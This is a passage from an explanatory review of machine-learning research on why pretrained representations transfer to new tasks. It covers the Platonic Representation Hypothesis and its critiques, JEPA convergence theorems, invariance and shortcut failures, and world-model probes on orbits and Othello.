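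They explain the growing sensitivity with a network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and learns features in order of size. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the pretraining error by σ². If we then add noise with variance γ² to every weight, the new feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the error, because the noise now disturbs it too. The overall change is

2dγ²σ − σ².

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, a feature of size 3 lowers the error by 3, but a feature of size 1 raises it by 1. Once only small features are left to learn, further pretraining improves the original network and makes the disturbed one worse.

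The results of Springer and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. The average damage from small amounts of noise is roughly proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so both teams measured nearly the same property but found opposite trends. Springer and colleagues point out that pretraining on web text rarely converges, while the gains from extra training in the earlier study came after the loss had levelled off. That would reconcile the two findings, but neither team followed one model both before and after its loss levelled off.

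A 2026 paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found that fine-tuning causes more forgetting as pretraining goes on. It examined whether lowering the learning rate makes the weights more sensitive. It tested this directly by continuing to pretrain SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the learning rate in the second half. Sensitivity was similar in both runs, contrary to the paper's other results, but 2,000 steps were probably too few to settle the question.

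The loss therefore can't predict how well a model will adapt. This doesn't mean that longer pretraining made OLMo-1B's features worse, since the model improved until fine-tuning changed its weights. An explanation of transfer has to include the data, the architecture and the optimiser. The data determine which encoders reach a low loss and which tasks they suit. The architecture limits which encoders a network can represent, and the optimiser's step size and running time affect which of these it reaches. HaoChen and Ma's theorem combines the data with the architecture but leaves out the optimiser. Liu and colleagues describe how an optimiser reaches one of several equally good solutions, but their proof that this solution transfers covers only the language of brackets.

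## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

If the data, architecture and optimiser all affect which solution training reaches, two networks trained separately could easily learn different features. Yet networks with very different objectives often do well on the same downstream tasks, possibly because they all learn to represent the structure of the world that produced their data. Transfer would then be much less surprising, because tasks involving diseases or distances also depend on that structure.

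To test this idea, researchers have to compare the networks' representations, and they usually do so by comparing which inputs each network represents similarly. They can't compare the numbers in the representations directly, because two networks may use different numbers of dimensions or encode the same information in a rotated form.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different kinds of data, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with photographs and sentences as the shadows in this case.

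Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For images and text it works like this:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, list the ten other pictures whose representations in a vision network are most similar to its own.
3. For each caption, make the same kind of list with a language model.
4. Count how many of the ten items are on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the pairs.

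A score of 1 means both networks find the same neighbours every time. If the two lists are unrelated, each item on one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other, so the expected score is about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with vision networks, and better vision networks had higher scores with language models. The highest score was about 0.16, which is well above chance but means the lists share only 1.6 of ten items on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

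They also compared 78 vision networks with one another, grouping them by how well they transferred to a standard set of downstream tasks. The networks that transferred best had the most similar representations. This is the most direct evidence linking convergence to transfer, but it has two possible explanations. Networks may transfer well because they have converged on the structure of the world, or networks that do well on the same tasks may have similar representations only because those tasks require them to separate the same categories.

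Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. The second cause assumes that there is one best representation, but there were many in the previous section's examples.

### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of events, and a contrastive method treats two observations as a positive pair if they occur close together in time. With enough data and a perfect optimiser, the representations satisfy

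f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. If two events each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with a probability of 0.0004, they co-occur four times as often as unrelated events would, and the logarithm is 1.39.

Suppose one network receives pictures of these events and another receives sounds. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sound, and no two events share a picture or a sound, the co-occurrence probabilities are the same for both networks. All their dot products are then equal, apart from the constant.

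The argument's weak point is its one-to-one assumption. A photograph of a leaf has many correct captions, and the caption "a leaf" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only when every kind of observation contains all the information about the event. They found that language and vision networks agreed more when captions were longer and more detailed, as we would expect if missing information is part of the problem.

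*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the wording of the hypothesis because a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The co-occurrence argument suggests a more definite target, a table of similarities, but only for the idealised world.

### Wide and deep networks get higher scores by chance

A similarity score between networks can rise with their size even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons for this.

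The first is width, the number of values in a representation. Many measures compare the overall geometry of two representations instead of lists of neighbours. One of them, linear CKA, adds up the squared correlations between the numbers in one representation and the numbers in the other, then rescales the total. With a limited sample, even unrelated numbers are slightly correlated, and wider representations have more of these chance correlations to add up. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with d numbers per item and n items, the score is roughly

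(d/n) / (1 + d/n).

With 1,024 items, this is about 0.5 when each item has 1,024 numbers and 0.89 when each has 8,192. The nearest-neighbour score does not have this problem, because its chance level, k/(n − 1), depends only on the number of neighbours k and the number of items n.

Depth can inflate similarity scores because researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

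Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They reassign the captions to the pictures at random, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. When the reported score is the best over all layers, they also take the best over all layers in each shuffle.

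They then repeated the comparison of language and vision networks with 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only nearby items showed no agreement after the correction, so the networks seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

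Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods. They did not explain why this would happen without the overall geometry also converging.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They assume that each object has a small number of attributes and that its representation is approximately a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The attributes belong to the object, while the weights, directions and noise depend on the network. Two suspension bridges share more attributes than a bridge and a teapot do, so any reasonably good network will put the two bridges closer together, but how close depends on the weights it gives to their attributes.

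Their model also predicts that networks should agree more on how to represent common things, because they have more data from which to estimate those representations. Bangachev and colleagues found this pattern in English, where language models and text-embedding models agreed more on the neighbours of frequent words than on those of rare ones.

### What happens with millions of pictures

A picture's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If the collection has only one other picture of a car, both networks will probably place it among the first car's nearest neighbours, even if one network is more sensitive to the car's angle and the other to its make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks still agree when closer matches are available.

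They kept the 1,024 original pairs as queries but enlarged the collection they searched for each network's neighbours. For DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion weights, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, which is less than one shared neighbour for every ten pictures. Scores for pairs of vision networks or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the measure can still detect similarity at that scale.

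The agreement also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is really agreement about broad categories. They seem right about the scale, but even this "coarse" agreement is about the closest 1% of a collection, which is enough to be useful for many tasks.

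The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models, many of them newer than those Huh and colleagues used. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. All the models were compared with the same vision network, so its limits may partly explain the levelling-off, although larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result.

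Another experiment replaced the one-to-one pairing with up to 11 captions per picture or 12 pictures per caption. The scores fell, even when any caption of the right picture counted as a match. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a flaw in the measure, because a picture's closest neighbours are then often other pictures with the same caption, and the text has no equivalent neighbours.

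To find out what the networks do share, they used ImageNet photographs with detailed generated captions. Under CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions in which representations vary most, vision and language networks agreed 83–92% as much as vision networks agreed with each other. The figure was only 51–58% when they compared the order of all the distances between photographs. Lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words improved agreement little, so missing detail probably isn't the only reason vision and language networks agree less.

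Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet categories, vision and language networks agreed 77–85% as much as vision networks agreed with each other, a higher percentage than for all the photographs together.

### A theorem about shared views

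Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, give conditions under which separately trained networks must learn the same representation. Their theorem covers joint-embedding methods in an idealised world with a finite number of states, or scenes. It assumes that:

- each picture or text identifies exactly one scene;
- the positive pairs for pictures and for texts connect the same scenes with the same probabilities;
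- each encoder reaches the population optimum;
- the optimum is unique up to rotation.

To prove this, we rewrite the picture encoder and the text encoder as functions of scenes, which we can do because each observation identifies its scene. The pairs connect the same scenes, so both encoders minimise the same function. If all the minimisers of that function are rotations of one another, so are the two encoders. A rotation preserves every distance, so this is much stronger agreement than shared neighbours.

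For whitened representations, uniqueness requires that the last property the encoder keeps be strictly more stable than the first one it discards. This is the same condition as in the spectral theory of matching views.

The theorem implies that what an encoder learns depends heavily on the choice of positive pairs. Balestriero and LeCun call two views good if they are separate observations of related scenes, such as two people's captions of one photograph, and bad if they are altered versions of a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden. Both versions of the caption keep its author's style, which has no counterpart in a photograph. Since the encoder keeps the most stable properties, it may represent this style instead of a scene property that varies more between the versions. Captions by two people share no style, so training on them doesn't lead the encoder to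 keep it.

They argue that predicting the next word resembles training on bad views. In the notation of the section on text, the loss for a word v after the context X is

−E_v·Θ(X) + log Σ_u exp(E_u·Θ(X)).

The first term rewards a match between the context and the next word, and the second prevents collapse. The context and the word come from the same document, so they share its style. This part of the argument is only an analogy, because the theorem about bad views assumes a single encoder and a whitened representation.

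### Training text encoders on good views

Balestriero and LeCun trained three text encoders with the same architecture on captions of 29,000 photographs, without showing them any pictures, and measured their agreement with DINOv2 on 1,000 new pairs. The nearest-neighbour score was 0.232 for good views, 0.132 for bad views and 0.122 for next-word prediction. Giving the next-word network two captions of the same photograph in one text raised its score only to 0.132. So the objective had to use the information about which captions belonged together; having it in the data wasn't enough.

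They then trained larger encoders on texts belonging to 940 million web images and tested them on the 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia.

| Text network | Weights | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-word prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
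| CLIP's text encoder | not compared by size | 0.124 |

The small encoder also scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B on 5,000 pairs from COCO (0.161 against 0.108). Both collections are small by the standard of Koepke and colleagues, so these scores mostly measure agreement about broad categories. A stricter test used a single rotation, fitted on 30,000 pairs, to pick the right caption for a new photograph from 1,000 candidates. The right caption ranked first for 47.8% of photographs with the good-view encoder and 33.5% with the next-word encoder.

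The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B has an important weakness. An image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts paired with each web image, so information about the images reached the text encoder indirectly. In a smaller trial, good views scored 0.107 with these captions but only 0.060 when the second text was a paraphrase written without access to the image. Scores also varied between training runs. A fourth run with a different penalty weight scored 0.121, which lowers the average from 0.184 to 0.168. The comparisons between objectives are more reliable because all three encoders trained on the same texts.

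Balestriero and LeCun also report that training with good views takes 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction. Their encoder scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-word network scored 0.111 after 900 million. But each good-view sample contains three texts, so the encoder used only 14 times less text. They also did not score the next-word network earlier in that run, so it may have reached 0.109 with fewer samples. Comparing equal numbers of samples partly avoids these problems. With 21.6 million samples each, smaller encoders scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-word prediction.

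### Two objections to the theorem

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that the uniqueness condition fails when both views always show the same scene, which looks like the ideal case. Every property of a scene is then perfectly stable, as with the eight photographs in the previous section, so the objective doesn't favor any of them over the others.

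Suppose there are four equally common scenes: a dog on a beach, a dog in a street, a bus on a beach and a bus in a street. A picture encoder with one output gives +1 to dogs and −1 to buses. A text encoder gives +1 to beaches and −1 to streets. Each encoder matches its pairs perfectly and its output has a variance of 1, so both are optimal. Yet their outputs are uncorrelated. The average squared difference between them is 2 whether or not the sign of one is reversed, which is the largest possible value when the better sign is chosen.

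The condition can hold if some pairs connect different scenes. For example, if a video follows a dog from the beach into the street more often than it cuts from a dog to a bus, the animal changes less often than the place. Balestriero and LeCun's formal definition allows such pairs, so Li's argument doesn't refute the theorem, but it does rule out the simplest reading of "two observations of one scene", unless the encoder has enough dimensions to keep every property.

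Li also argues that the theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, because a caption rarely identifies a scene completely. Balestriero and LeCun themselves acknowledge that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly. The experiments are still good evidence that the choice of pairs affects agreement, but they don't confirm the theorem's explanation of why.

The second objection is about the penalty Balestriero and LeCun used in their experiments, which pushes representations towards a bell curve. They had proved uniqueness only for whitening and assumed it for this penalty. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructed cases where the assumption is false.

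The simplest case has two scenes, each in two kinds of light, and an encoder that outputs one number. An encoder that ignores the light can output at most two values, which match a bell curve poorly. The outputs −1.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 match it much better, although two views of one scene may then get different numbers. Xu proved that this encoder's total loss is below 0.369, while every encoder that ignores the light has a loss above 0.417. Every optimal encoder therefore represents the light to some extent. Swapping the two values within a scene can also give another optimal encoder that is not a rotation of the first.

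Xu found a similar failure in a world with 513 scenes and 512 outputs, even with exact whitening. This world is unusual because two scenes make up half the data, and the proof guarantees only that more than 0.015% of the variance comes from irrelevant details. The examples show that the assumption must be proved for each kind of data, but not how much the problem matters for real photographs.

### What convergence would explain about transfer

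Shared neighbourhoods would help explain why such different training objectives work for the same tasks. If most good encoders put pictures of the same kind of object near one another, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average should work with any of them. The evidence supports this for broad categories.

The evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features is much weaker for finer distinctions. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 identify the main object in a photograph about equally well, but DINOv3 is much better at estimating distance. Networks can evidently learn similar features for objects and still differ greatly in other features that matter for downstream tasks.

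Networks may also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. Many train on similar web data with similar architectures, and Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for systems that perform like people. These similarities may also lead networks to ignore the same information, such as colour when every training program distorts it.

Even if separately trained networks all learned the same features, that would not explain why those features are useful for the tasks people choose. Networks that all sorted photographs by file name would agree completely, but their features would be of little use for most of those tasks.

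Xu used a small artificial task to test how representations can agree without being useful for prediction. Each input had a scene, S, and a detail, U, both either +1 or −1, and the next token depended on S + 2U. An encoder trained to match views of the same scene represented S almost perfectly. With slight noise added to its output, a linear probe predicted the token with a log loss of 0.674, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. The same probe reached 0.387 on an encoder trained to predict the token, which had kept the detail. When Xu made the token depend on the scene alone, the view-matching encoder did slightly better than the token-predicting one.

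## When do learned features fail on new tasks?

In Xu's artificial task, the encoder failed because training had made it discard a detail that the next token depended on. This also happens with real photographs. But even when the encoder has kept the relevant information, features can fail because a classifier relies on something else or because no single rule can extract that information.

### Views that remove what a task needs

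In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained three encoders that differed only in how their training photographs were altered. All three were 50-layer convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. Training for the "spatial" encoder used cropping and mirroring, training for the "appearance" encoder used colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, and training for the default encoder used all of these.

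To measure what each encoder had learned to ignore, they first altered 1,000 new photographs and calculated the cosine similarity between the representations before and after, where 1 means the alteration made no difference. For rotation, the similarity was 0.70 with the spatial encoder and 0.09 with the appearance encoder. For greyscale conversion, it was 0.65 with the spatial encoder and 1.00 with the appearance encoder. None of the encoders had been trained on rotated photographs, so the spatial encoder's insensitivity had spread to related changes.

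They then froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers and regressions on new tasks. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last three give R², where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 96 | 92 | 84 | 55 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 87 | 65 | 57 | 25 |
| Kinds of flower | 83 | 74 | 20 | 21 |
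| Positions of facial features (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Positions of facial features (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Human poses | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The appearance encoder was no better than an untrained one at identifying flowers, presumably because it had learned to ignore colour. The spatial encoder was worse than an untrained one on 300W, where the task is to locate the eyes, nose and mouth precisely. Pretraining can therefore produce features that are less useful for a task than random ones.

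Some of the information sometimes remains. In artificial scenes, a nonlinear regression could partly recover an object's colour from the appearance encoder (R² of 0.56, against 0.93 for the spatial one). Joining the representations of all three encoders gave 81% on flowers and 0.65 on 300W. The representation being three times as large explains only part of this, because joining three default encoders gave 0.52 on 300W.

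### Shortcuts

An encoder can also keep a feature that causes problems on later tasks, such as a shortcut, which correlates with the right answer in the labelled data only by accident. Suppose chest X-rays come from two hospitals, and each one's scanner leaves a faint pattern across the whole picture. Like the photographer's watermark, the pattern survives cropping, so an encoder trained to match views will tend to keep it.

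In this invented example, 80% of the patients at the first hospital have a disease, and 20% of those at the second. The encoder also represents a visible sign of the disease, which is present in 75% of sick patients and absent in 75% of healthy ones. If a patient at the first hospital doesn't show the sign, the probability of disease is still

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 57%.

At the second hospital, a patient who does show the sign has only a 43% chance of having the disease. The most accurate classifier therefore labels everyone at the first hospital sick and everyone at the second healthy. It is right for 80% of new patients from these hospitals, while the sign alone would be right for 75%. If the mix of patients at the two hospitals later reverses, the classifier's accuracy falls to 20%, while the sign's stays at 75%.

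Pretraining only partly causes this kind of failure. The encoder made the scanner easy to identify, but the classifier could use it to predict the disease only because the two were correlated in the labelled data. Testing each hospital separately would reveal the problem, because the classifier gives every patient in the same hospital the same answer. Training on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital would prevent it.

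### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the structure behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine those next positions.

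Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how the network generalises from a few examples. It's easiest to explain with the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of the board:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on 100 labelled examples.
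3. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for new sequences of moves.

A network that relies on the board should give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. Each property has its own score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

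For the orbits, the labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a predictor that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁m₂/r². A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance r. When the program did the same for a simple nearest-neighbour predictor that received the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

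The Othello networks had a similar weakness. More than 99% of their top-ranked moves were legal, but the transformer scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. The transformer had apparently learned mainly what it needed to list the legal moves.

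Even so, pretraining helped a great deal. The pretrained transformer scored 95.6% at predicting which player had more tiles on the board, while the same network trained from scratch scored 75.4%. Pretraining improved all five architectures on all three new tasks of this kind. A network can therefore transfer well without learning the full structure of the game.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 on five solar systems. They gave the models the planets' positions and ten values of the force for each system, then asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models, because the test was small and the researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces.

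### Did the network lack the physics, or did fine-tuning destroy it?

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network it is testing, and so changes it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this change caused the apparent failure. They repeated the orbital experiment with a frozen network and a linear probe, and recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had lowered the error through another kind of shortcut, relying on quantities that stay constant along an orbit, such as mass, and discarding those that change, such as speed and distance.

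In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a problem in the pretrained network itself. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own embedding, starting from random values. The network therefore had to learn which intervals are next to each other. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained embeddings, R² was only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as blurred clouds. Internò and colleagues probed activations further inside the network, so the two findings may be compatible.

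Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. For a short time step Δ, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ²·a(t),

where a(t) is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, and a linear probe recovered the force from it with an R² of 0.999. A network that saw 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse instead (R² of 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). It also predicted orbits more accurately, so a lower prediction error went with a less precise representation of the force.

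The remedy depends on which explanation applies. If fine-tuning destroys useful features, freezing the encoder will preserve them. If the encoder never learned those features, the pretraining has to change.

### Identical outputs from different internal structures

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that two networks can produce the same output but differ in how well they could learn something new. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if the pieces for independent concepts interfere with one another. They call the opposite a unified, factored representation.

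A network that draws a symmetrical face can compute the distance from the centre line once and use it for both sides, or it can learn each side separately. Both versions draw the same face. But if we train them further on a few points showing a larger left eye, the first will tend to enlarge both eyes, while the second may change only the left one.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The team took the architecture of the network that draws a skull, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture.

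The two networks produced skulls that looked the same, but many hidden units in the bred network responded symmetrically and corresponded to parts of the skull. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull became symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or close one eye, but in the trained network it distorted the skull.

This shows that networks can produce identical outputs without having similar internal structure, but it is weak evidence about transfer. The paper covers three pictures, relies largely on visual inspection to assess the networks' structure, and doesn't measure how quickly the networks learn a new task. Each trained network also learned from only one picture, so it had no other faces from which to learn that faces are symmetrical.

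For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely on inconsistent behaviour as evidence of fractured representations. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Examples like these can't establish whether a model's representation is fractured, because inconsistent answers may have other causes and correct answers don't rule out a fractured representation.

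*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two members of that team and others, reports a more measurable result. They trained a second network to compress the first network's hidden activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, where a small transformer usually memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the added reward, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Regular internal structure therefore went with faster generalisation, but only within one task, and the team has not yet tested the method on language models.

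### One concept with several directions

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for a related problem in 46 full-sized image encoders. They used pictures that show numbers as dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. For each kind of picture, they paired similar examples of "two" and "three" and averaged the differences between their representations to find the direction in which the encoder represents the change from two to three. They then tested whether the differences for individual pairs pointed in this direction more than chance would explain, both for the same kind of picture and for other kinds. They did the same for other concepts.

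| Change | Same kind of picture | Different kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% of tests | 46.9% of tests |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |

Most encoders represent these changes consistently within one kind of picture, but often use different directions for different kinds. In DINOv3, the average cosine similarity between the directions for the change from two to three was 0.47 to 0.61 within one kind and at most 0.12 between kinds. A linear probe trained to tell two from three on handwritten digits would probably fail on raised fingers, although a new probe trained on fingers might work well.

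SigLIP, which is trained on captions, shared directions across all four kinds of picture, with cosines between 0.17 and 0.54. Captions may help because the word "three" can describe any of the four kinds, but SigLIP also differs from DINOv3 in other ways. In general, encoders whose directions were more consistent within one kind of picture also shared them more across kinds.

Sonthalia and colleagues show that large encoders can represent one concept in separate ways, and that this can limit what a linear probe learns. They examined only the final representation, so they don't show whether the internal computations are fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

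### What a representation needs for reuse

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives exact conditions for reusing a representation. Its theory starts with a list of future tasks. Two inputs are in the same state if every task on the list has the same answer for both. For example, if the tasks are to identify which of five crops a leaf comes from and whether it is rusty or healthy, there are ten states. Adding a task can split states but never merge them.

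A frozen encoder has to meet two conditions to work on a new task. Structural accessibility requires that inputs needing different answers get different representations. Coordinate consistency requires that one rule can interpret the representations of all inputs.

Meng and colleagues tested the second condition by applying reversible transformations to the output of a frozen encoder. The reuse score was 0.41 for the original output and did not change when every image had the same transformation. It fell to 0.34 with two different transformations, 0.18 with eight and 0.02 when each image had its own. Undoing the transformations restored the original score, so no information had been lost. The researchers created this inconsistency themselves, but the separate directions for digits and fingers may be a milder case that arises naturally.

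They also added a training objective that preserves chosen distinctions. On new tasks that needed those distinctions, the objective raised the reuse score by 0.17 when there were at most 16 labelled examples per state. With all the labels, the gain was 0.02, within the margin of error. On artificial scenes where the new tasks needed other distinctions, the same objective lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.60, although both versions of the network solved the original task perfectly.

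The conditions apply to any encoder because they follow almost directly from the definitions. The experiments, however, used only fairly small image networks trained on labels or on relations between images, not on unlabelled data alone.

### What can be predicted before trying the task?

A measure that uses no labels can't predict by itself whether features will work on a new task, because its score is the same whether the task's labels are real or assigned by coin toss. But it can warn of a failure if the user knows which distinctions the task needs.

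Ericsson and Gouk's invariance scores measure how similar an encoder's features remain when an image is altered. A score of 1.00 under greyscale conversion is a clear warning for anyone who wants to identify flowers, because it means that removing colour barely changes the features. Measuring invariance is safer than guessing it from the list of training alterations, because the spatial encoder was less sensitive to changes in lighting on one set of objects (0.90) than the appearance encoder (0.79). But the scores don't reliably predict which encoder will do better on a task. The appearance encoder was far more sensitive to position than the spatial one, yet the two did about equally well on human poses.

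Other measures have a weaker record of predicting transfer. Pretraining loss is unreliable, and longer pretraining can even make a model harder to fine-tune. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of dimensions that a network's last hidden layer effectively uses strongly predicted test accuracy, but this was accuracy on the network's own task rather than transfer. Like uniformity, any measure based only on the cloud of representations ignores which photographs are close together.

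The inductive bias probe uses invented labels instead of real ones. Vafa and colleagues divided the probe's first score by one minus its second, and reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and results on the three new Othello tasks. They concluded that networks with better scores transfer better, but they reported the correlations without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's tables gives almost the same sizes, but shows that networks with higher ratios did worse. The four networks with the highest ratios had no pretraining, and each did worse on every task than its pretrained counterpart.

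The theory of Meng and colleagues allows one firm prediction, that no classifier on the frozen encoder can get every answer right if structural accessibility fails. A user can look for this failure by taking a few pairs of examples that need different answers and checking whether the encoder gives both examples in a pair the same features. Exact matches are rare, though, and a near match may mean only that the classifier needs more labels.

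None of these checks would catch the scanner shortcut, because it depends on the labels as well as the encoder. The simplest way to find it is to test the classifier on a few patients from the place where doctors will use it. If the mix of patients at the two hospitals had reversed, 20 labelled X-rays would probably be enough, because the classifier would get about 4 of them right instead of 16.

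## Why is there still no general theory?

Each explanation so far covers one kind of objective, one part of training or one way of comparing networks. A general theory would use the data, architecture, objective and optimiser to predict, before any testing, how well the finished representation will work on different tasks. For example, it would have predicted that DINOv3 would beat SigLIP 2 by about 13 points at assigning a category to every pixel, and do slightly worse at naming the main object in an image. It would also predict failures, such as the pretrained encoder that was worse than an untrained one at locating eyes and mouths.

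A general theory would have to do better than rules of thumb such as looking at an encoder's ImageNet score. That score predicts performance fairly well on recognition tasks with many labels, but not on skin lesions, and a theory would be most valuable for unusual tasks like that one.

### Maximising mutual information

One general proposal is that good features keep as much information as possible. The mutual information between X and Y measures how much we learn about one from seeing the other:

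I(X; Y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ].

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are unrelated. In 1988, Ralph Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle, which is to choose the representation that has the most mutual information with the input. In the version for joint-embedding methods, the encoder maximises the mutual information between the representations of two views. Minimising a contrastive loss seems to do this. If the encoder has to pick the true partner from K candidates, log K minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, provided the incorrect candidates are independent random draws.

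In the invented leaf example, two views agree about rust 95% of the time and about the light 60%. With natural logarithms, rust contributes 0.495 to the mutual information and the light 0.020. An encoder that can represent only one of them should therefore keep rust, as in the spectral account.

However, mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of code. Suppose one encoder outputs 1 or 2 for the two kinds of rusty view and 3 or 4 for the two kinds of healthy view, while another outputs 1 or 4 for rusty views and 2 or 3 for healthy ones. Both codes reach the maximum mutual information of 0.515. A linear classifier can separate rusty from healthy views perfectly with the first code, but gets at most 75% right with the second.

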